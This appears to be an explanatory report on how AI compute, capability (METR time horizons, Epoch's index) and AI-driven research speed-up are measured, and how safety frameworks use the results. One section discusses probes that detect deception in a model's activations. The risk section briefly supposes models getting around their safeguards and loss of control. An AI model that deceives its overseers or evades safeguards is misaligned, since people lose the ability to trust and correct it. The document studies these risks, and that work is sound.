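Even the unit of training compute is not fully stable, because Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, although chips can perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic can therefore almost double a model's training compute on the same chips in the same time. Two inspectors with complete access to the same company could still report different totals, which is an example of what JCGM calls definitional uncertainty.

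### The comparison with CFCs

A treaty on AI might not need an exact conversion from FLOP to harm. Tonnes of CFCs also measured a source of harm, and the Montreal Protocol worked without an agreed conversion from tonnes to ozone loss. But the protocol's negotiators weighted different CFCs using chemistry that does not change from year to year. Nobody has comparable weights for converting a 2020 FLOP into a 2026 FLOP, or training computation into computation used to answer queries.

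Ending CFC production also removed the main source of new damage, whereas a cap on training compute would not stop AI from becoming more capable. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under such a cap. To hold capability steady, a government would have to keep lowering the cap, and it could not measure the required rate directly with an instrument.

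The step from capability to harm is even more uncertain. CFCs damaged ozone whatever their manufacturers intended, whereas most AI computation harms nobody. Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capability and systemic risk as poorly understood, and note that a dangerous ability may become less dangerous as people build defences against it. Two governments could therefore agree exactly on a model's training compute and still disagree about whether the model was dangerous, just as scientists who agreed on the amount of strontium-90 in milk disagreed about the leukaemia risk.

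### Could a treaty limit compute?

The main argument for using compute in a treaty is that the alternatives are worse. Inspectors can count chips but not copies of an algorithm. Large training runs are also expensive, so a limit would affect few organisations. Construction gives some warning, since a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. But Finke cites a frontier facility built in only about four months, and so recommends that any country leaving such a treaty give four months' notice.

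The best argument against governing compute is that some dangerous systems may need little of it. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, concede this for specialised models. A limit strict enough to cover small dangerous systems would also cover many harmless ones. Sastry and colleagues also warn that controls could concentrate power, expose private data and encourage countries to find ways around them.

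How far rivals could check compliance depends on how much access they allow each other. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, five of which need no permission from the country under suspicion:

- satellite and infrared images
- whistleblowers
- monitoring of electricity use
- customs records
- financial records

The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to check what governments declare about their nuclear activities. But a government could hide AI work by putting a data centre underground and pumping the heat into a lake, building it inside a power station, buying chips through shell companies, or spreading the work over several small sites. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend combining methods, and their other five methods depend on inspections or on rules for the chips.

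Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more optimistic, even though they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They conclude that, with serious effort, countries could be able to verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years. One of their schemes would need special monitoring hardware in each data centre and a shared facility, checked by both sides, that could analyse the results without revealing secrets. Governments could then verify what the chips were doing as well as how many there were, but only with each other's consent.

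Chips already record their temperature, power draw and memory use, and operators could share this telemetry before anyone signs a treaty. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings taken once a second to distinguish training from other work, with 98.2% accuracy when the operator was honest. One proposal is for publicly funded computing centres, such as the one that runs Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, to publish their telemetry with a record of what the chips were doing, so that researchers could calibrate their methods on known work.

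The operator's own software reports the telemetry, so a dishonest operator could forge the signals or replay old ones. Sensors outside the chip that pick up its electromagnetic emissions would be harder to fool, but they might reveal a company's secrets. A voluntary scheme would also attract mainly operators whom nobody suspects.

Compute is probably still the best quantity for a treaty meant to limit who can train very large models, because rivals can already check part of it without each other's consent. It is much less suitable for deciding when the danger has passed. Finke considers which conditions should allow governments to relax a cap, and finds that the easily verified ones generally track the risk less accurately.

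### Readings from inside a model

Developers can also record a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Anyone with the same model, input and settings can reproduce these numbers almost exactly, more closely than two laboratories measuring fallout in the same milk would agree. If some pattern in the activations reliably accompanied deception, it might serve as a direct reading of a dangerous tendency.

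Researchers look for patterns of deception inside a model by collecting its activations from examples of honest and deceptive answers and training a simple program, called a probe, to tell them apart. The probe can then score any new answer. But researchers first have to decide which examples count as deception, and the probe might be responding to something else the deceptive examples share, such as their subject or style. Chemists could confirm the presence of strontium-90 by counting the decays of the yttrium-90 it produced, but no one has an equally independent way to confirm that a pattern of activations is an intention to deceive.

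The scores also lack a common unit, because each model arranges its activations differently and researchers must train a new probe for each one. Outsiders cannot record any activations unless they have a copy of the model or the developer gives them access.

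## How are AI capabilities measured, and how firm are the numbers?

Most of the evidence about AI capabilities comes from giving models tasks and seeing whether they succeed, which anyone who can pay to use a model can do without access to its activations. The best-known attempt to turn the results into a number with a unit is the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. By November 2026 it had risen to 27 hours. The evidence that the horizon is growing rapidly is much firmer than the evidence for any single value.

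### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts from 170 tasks, most of them in software. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a list of commands). Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, by up to 30 times, takes eight hours. A computer program scores every answer.

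METR then follows these steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours (√(1 × 4) = 2).
2. Each model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it edit files and run programs.
3. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
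4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve is a logistic function. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives it in a form equivalent to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The chance that the model completes a task is p, and the task's length is t. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one-half when t equals h. The slope, β, controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best match the model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large group of similar ones. Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any other success rate:

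t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

On the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, summarised METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5: 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These results imply a β of about 0.815. With h at 137 minutes, the calculation for 80% is:

137 × (1/4)^(1/0.815) ≈ 137 × 0.18 ≈ 25 minutes

The same curve gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task and a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99% horizons because, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, including very short ones.

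A 50% horizon is an average, so a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work alone, because it is based on the time people take, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete.

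### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

In the original paper, 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour. Someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised would draw very different conclusions from the two figures.

Part of this gap comes from the shape of the curve. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. A logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for them. METR showed this by counting every Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline number, fell from 12 hours to nine even though the results were strictly better.

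Other curves fit the data about as well. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied two methods to a collection of mathematical programming problems: METR's, and one that uses a curve in which success falls exponentially with the time a person needs. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper recommends reading a horizon as a summary of results on one benchmark, since it depends on which tasks are chosen and which people are timed.

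### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| METR's estimate | Model | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | Original 170 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original suite |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | Enlarged suite of 228 |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks |

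Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and thought the pace might have increased in 2024. Later estimates confirmed that it had. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months.

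METR published its own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It also reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, and found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the 50-minute time horizon of March 2025 would have grown to about six hours by then, not 27.

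The 2025 paper extended its trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and reached dates between late 2028 and early 2031. Starting from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months gives a date around September 2027. This date is only arithmetic, since nobody knows whether the pace will hold, but it shows how strongly such forecasts depend on the doubling time.

Models did less well on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that developers improve models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well when a program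 can check the answer at once, but much less well when success is hard to define or slow to appear, as in choosing a new research direction. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

The recent acceleration may therefore cover fewer kinds of task than the chart suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that developers had not trained for in the same way, although the data were too sparse to rule one out.

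### An interval from 5 to 66 hours

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, whereas Shanklin thought his ozone readings at Halley might be accurate to about 10%. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from its tasks and the model's attempts, and refitting the curve each time. A wide interval means the estimate depends heavily on which tasks happen to be in the sample.

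METR had too few long tasks. The January 2026 revision, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to only 31, and none took over 30 hours. Short tasks could not make up for this shortage. As *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out, Opus 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time on tasks of 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes added almost no information.

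One attempt at a task gives information about the curve's position in proportion to p × (1 − p), where p is the model's chance of completing the task. This product is 0.25 for a task the model completes half the time and about 0.02 for one it completes 98% of the time, so one attempt at the harder task gives as much information as about 13 attempts at the easier one.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Measuring longer tasks reliably would be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

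One noisy estimate can change a forecaster's mind. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that this was much too conservative because of the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, though she did not take that figure literally. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but it comes from different tasks.

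The confidence interval covers the choice of tasks but leaves out several other sources of error. METR estimated how much they might matter for recent models:

| Source of error | Possible effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Choice of tasks (already in the interval) | Often a factor of 2 either way |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Including tasks that are publicly available | Usually small, but 40% lower without them for Opus 4.6 |
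| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range from 0% to 60% |

The third of these rows depends on very few tasks. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the Opus 4.6 estimate from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because the model did very well on a handful of public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR suspects the drop reflects noise in a small sample more than any unfair advantage.

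Most of these corrections would lower the 50% horizon, so the published values for the strongest models are more likely to be too high than too low. METR also found a mistake in its fitting procedure, and correcting it in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

### Why the growth rate is firmer than the level

The method measures AI systems against the time humans take to complete tasks, and those times are rough. About 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of METR's best estimate of a task's true length. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid human times and relied on an expert's estimate, which is typically less accurate.

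ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how these errors would affect the results. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. But doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The logarithmic scale explains the difference. Suppose every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks. Every model's horizon then doubles too, and:

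log(2h) = log 2 + log h

All the points on the chart move up by the same distance, so the line through them keeps its slope. An error changes the doubling time only if its size differs between long and short tasks.

Failed human attempts cause another error. In the largest of METR's original task sets, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. METR averages only the successful times, but many of those who failed would presumably have needed longer, so leaving them out makes tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failures raises horizons by 28–47%, which would offset some of the corrections that lower them.

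The check could not rule out one bias. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, its time estimates for those tasks would be too short. The newest models' measured horizons would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

The November update adds uncertainty because METR changed the tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR estimates the new tasks would take people far longer than the original ones. METR's earlier analysis found that about one estimate in five was wrong by more than a factor of four. When the British Antarctic Survey replaced its instrument at Halley, Shanklin ran the old and new ones side by side. An equivalent check here would be to measure the same models on both sets of tasks.

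### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic axis, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes covers the same distance as a rise from 30 minutes to five hours. Readers naturally assume the two represent similar progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult each task is for AI using item response theory, a set of statistical methods exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. By this measure, a task that most models fail is difficult, however long it takes a person. They compared each task's difficulty with the time it takes a person and allowed the relationship to be curved, whereas METR's formula requires a straight line.

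Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human over most of the range, but hardly at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that could do two-minute tasks was therefore close to doing half-hour ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. This version of the curve also predicted results on tasks not used to fit it better than METR's did.

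This criticism applies less to the current figures, because the flat stretch mainly affects older models, those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also do not dispute the exponential growth. Over the whole range, human time is a good guide to difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted a straight line to METR's tasks and found that the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation in difficulty, though a fit that good overall can still hide a flat stretch.

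The finding matters more for the future, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty must keep rising along the same straight line as tasks get longer. If difficulty hardly increases between, say, a 40-hour task and a 400-hour one, the horizon could suddenly jump tenfold with little improvement in the models. If it increases steeply, models could improve a great deal while the horizon barely moved.

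The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to AI success in some other fields. METR found only a weak relationship between the two on tests of video understanding, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues with a similar result for a broad range of economically useful tasks.

### Are the tasks like real work?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* challenges the common reading of the chart, that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, and questions how closely the tasks resemble real work. METR's own results support much of this criticism. Its tasks come with complete instructions and an automatic test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people, shifting goals and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on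 messier tasks of the same length. METR later found that success rates dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

The people METR timed were also new to each task. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to solve some problems from METR's own software than the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a newcomer eight hours might therefore take an experienced employee about 30 to 90 minutes. METR acknowledges this and compares its measurements to the work of a new hire or a freelancer.

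METR replies that realism affects the level more than the trend. Success rates on the messier tasks rose about as fast as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau. Horizons on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real software problems, grew even faster. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface, and found exponential growth there too, from very different starting points. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* notes that one of the original paper's authors has answered the methodological critics and stands by its central findings.

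Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on that work, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

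The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that the same models' 80% horizons on METR's tasks are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data implied, and 41 times longer than Google's implied. He also argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

Naam's comparison is weakened by his lack of METR measurements for these models, which he had to infer from another index. Some of the tasks that staff give an agent may also be impossible, as he acknowledges, whereas a person has completed every task in METR's original suite at least once.

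Growth also looks faster in the 50% figures than in the 80% ones. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and 46% in October. If success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the horizon grew 3.6-fold in those seven months, doubling every 3.8 months. This estimate is rough because staff may have changed what they asked the agents to do. It still fits the view that METR's chart overstates what models can do in ordinary work by a factor of ten or more but shows roughly the right rate of improvement.

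### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's rival measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. It does not depend on how long people take to do the tasks. No single benchmark can cover several years of progress, because early models fail almost every question on a hard test and later models get almost every question right on an easy one. Some models have taken both tests, so a statistician can use their results to place the tests on one scale.

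The index also uses item response theory. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and an a of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 would score 50%, one at 150 would score 73%, and one at 160 would score 88%.

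The formula works equally well if every C and D increases by the same amount, so Epoch AI had to choose reference points for the scale. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point difference is therefore as large as the gap between those two models, but doesn't correspond to a particular number of hours or tasks. Nguyen and Fithian observe that leaving out an external measure such as human time lets Epoch AI combine many benchmarks but makes the result harder to interpret.

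Analysts already use the index to measure how fast capabilities are advancing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

### Do scores only rank models?

"Twice as fast" makes sense only if a point on the index represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more percentage point on a benchmark may be a trivial improvement or an enormous one. For example, if the task is to make scientific breakthroughs, going from never succeeding to occasionally succeeding matters far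 more than any later increase. Lewis accepts that a higher score is usually evidence of a better model. On this view, researchers can use scores to rank models, but not to measure how much better one is than another or to tell whether progress is speeding up.

Equal steps on Epoch AI's scale have a meaning because, on any one benchmark, each additional point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. But a statistician could choose a different formula that stretches the top of the scale, changes the shape of the curve to match, and reproduces the same scores just as well. Progress that looked steady on the first scale would then appear to be accelerating.

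Thermometers once had a similar problem. A mercury thermometer and an alcohol one that agree at the freezing and boiling points of water can differ in between, because the liquids expand unevenly. Physicists resolved this with a theory of heat that defines temperature independently of any particular liquid, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability.

Lewis's objection applies only partly to the time horizon, because an hour is a real unit. A model that can complete 20-hour tasks can take on jobs twice as long as one limited to 10-hour tasks, whether or not the second 10 hours were harder to achieve than the first. Someone deciding what work to delegate can use that fact directly. The objection does apply when people treat the trend line as a measure of underlying ability and extrapolate it.

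Nguyen and Fithian give some evidence that even then the line is not arbitrary. They calculated each model's ability from its successes and failures, without converting it into human time, and rescaled the results to fit METR's chart. The points nearly matched METR's. They conclude that METR may inadvertently be measuring a general ability at software tasks and expressing it in hours. The agreement is a reason to trust the data, but it can't show that equal distances on the scale represent equal amounts of ability, because both methods use a logistic curve.

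### How the test set-up changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzles like simple video games, whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

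A set-up includes the software that passes information to the model, the tools the model can use and the way it keeps track of earlier steps. None of these changes the model itself, yet here they accounted for almost 30 percentage points. They can also change which model ranks higher. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. That is higher than Astra's score on the same set-up but lower than Astra's score on an adapted one. A fair comparison of the two at their best would require a set-up adapted to Fable as well.

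Both of Astra's scores are correct, but they measure different things. A standard set-up is better for comparing models, because it tests every model under the same conditions. Capability, however, means what a model can do when its users set it up to do its best, and an adapted set-up measures that better, since a company or a criminal with a strong reason to use the model would not stick to the standard software. A low score on a standard set-up therefore cannot establish that a model lacks an ability.

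Some tests are less sensitive to the set-up. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* recalls that METR tried OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding software in place of its usual set-up and found no significant difference. No general rule predicts how much a better set-up will help, so testers have to check for each benchmark, and again as models change.

### A model's best and its reliable performance

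Most benchmarks report the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, November 2026) argues that this score reflects what a model can do at its best and hides its failures on easy questions. The paper's test has 544 questions that people find easy, based on questions that at least one model had answered wrongly.

On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of a set of easy questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then asked each question several times, added close variants, and gave credit only if the model was consistently right. The five models' average score fell to 86%.

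The best a model can do is the better guide to misuse, because someone trying to design a weapon can make many attempts and keep the one that works. Someone who lets a model run a power grid needs to know what it can do reliably, because a single failure could do serious harm. METR's 50% horizon is closer to a measure of the best a model can do. Its 80% horizon is a step towards measuring reliability, but a model that fails one task in five is still far from reliable.

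The models' basic abilities were also uneven. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text questions. METR's original tasks mostly avoid images because models were better at text, so a model could have a long time horizon and still misread a simple picture.

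## Can a capability score be read as a level of danger?

A high score on a capability test shows that a model can do a task. Concluding that the model is dangerous takes several further claims, most of which rest on judgement. A low score is easier to use, because a model that cannot do a task cannot cause the harms that depend on doing it. AI companies built their safety rules around this difference, and the rules have become harder to apply as models have improved.

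### From a score to a catastrophe

Suppose a model correctly answers difficult questions about growing viruses. Anyone who concludes that it could bring about an epidemic is relying on five premises, where X is an ability such as helping to make a pathogen:

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model can do X | Capability evaluations |
| X is enough for serious harm | Trials that compare people with and without the model, and experts' views on what else an attacker needs |
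| The model or a user would attempt it | Tests of how models behave, and the record of past attackers |
| Safeguards would fail | Testers' attempts to get past them |
| Society would not absorb the blow | Experience of past epidemics, blackouts and cyberattacks |

Most of the measurements in wide use, including METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index, address only what a model can do. The premises combine like this:

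P(harm) = P(can) × P(enough) × P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail) × P(not absorbed)

Each probability assumes that the premises before it hold. If a test raises P(can) from 50% to 100%, the overall probability only doubles. If two people accept the same test score, but one thinks each of the remaining four premises is three times as likely as the other does, their overall estimates differ by a factor of 81 (3⁴).

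The formula can also understate the danger. It describes one route to harm, and a generally capable model opens many. The later premises also depend on capability, since a more capable model can find more ways around its safeguards. For loss of control, capability affects almost every premise except whether the model would make the attempt.

### How safety frameworks turn scores into action

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which test results call for which precautions. In 2025, one threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was a model's ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

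In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. For every earlier model, the company had clearly ruled out that the model was over the capability threshold requiring these safeguards. It could not do so for Opus 4, so it applied them without having established that the model was over the threshold. It added filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tightened its protection of the model's parameters against theft.

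Some of the evidence came from a small trial that Anthropic reported in the model's system card. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 scored 63%. The trial tested whether the model made planning easier, so it could not show whether someone with a good plan would succeed in a laboratory, or whether anyone would try.

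Under a rule of this kind, a company raises its safeguards when its tests no longer provide reassurance, so the timing depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. This is a reasonable precaution, but outsiders cannot treat the decision as a reading of danger.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026, when it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that September, says the company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, the number of chips working on reinforcement learning for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved other models onto the idle chips, which offset about 85% of the drop. The threshold changed where the work took place and which models it involved, but hardly reduced the total number of chips in use.

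A model can also cross a threshold without being very dangerous. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

### The speed-up of AI research

That threshold concerns how much AI speeds up AI research, which may be more closely tied to danger than any test score is. If the research goes much faster, new abilities arrive sooner, and safety researchers and governments have less time to prepare for them. The speedup could also compound, as better models help build still better ones.

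Some figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By mid-August, agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday, equivalent to about one agent per researcher running day and night. That figure measures running time, not how much useful work the agents did.

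The agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours is more informative. It doubled between March and October. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. But people still directed much of the work. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

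The speed-up people get from AI has become harder to measure by experiment. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment that randomly assigned whether experienced software developers could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment with newer models, some developers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take an AI two hours and a person 20. Because the experiment was missing tasks like these, on which AI helps most, METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than it had measured and that the method had become unreliable.

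### METR's study of Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, METR instead measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use.

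The main indicator was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

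METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to reveal that there were redactions and how far its findings depended on them. The headline figure also draws on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes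 that an earlier estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7, and that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

The difference matters because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI must be a plausible cause. She judges from METR's study that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it might cross it imminently.

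In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just under two and conceded that the true value might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. With an interval as wide as 1.5 to 2.8, nobody can tell whether the true value is above or below two, so a company can honestly choose the description it prefers.

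### What would a doubling mean?

Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers. Her argument starts from effective compute, a measure of capability that combines hardware and software:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

The total growth rate is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. If each factor supplied half of the earlier growth and only software then sped up, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. If software had supplied two-thirds of the earlier growth, 2.5 times as fast would be enough. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

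Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same chips, doubling software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. New ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates a speed-up of about ten, meaning that Anthropic's researchers get ten days of work done each day. The company's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12.

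The argument is clear, but each step magnifies any measurement error. With software supplying half of the earlier growth, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for overall progress becomes about 2.6 to 25 for labour. The match with the staff's own estimates adds little support. In May, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that its staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because few people took part and partly because people judge their own speed-up badly.

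### Measuring oversight as well as speed

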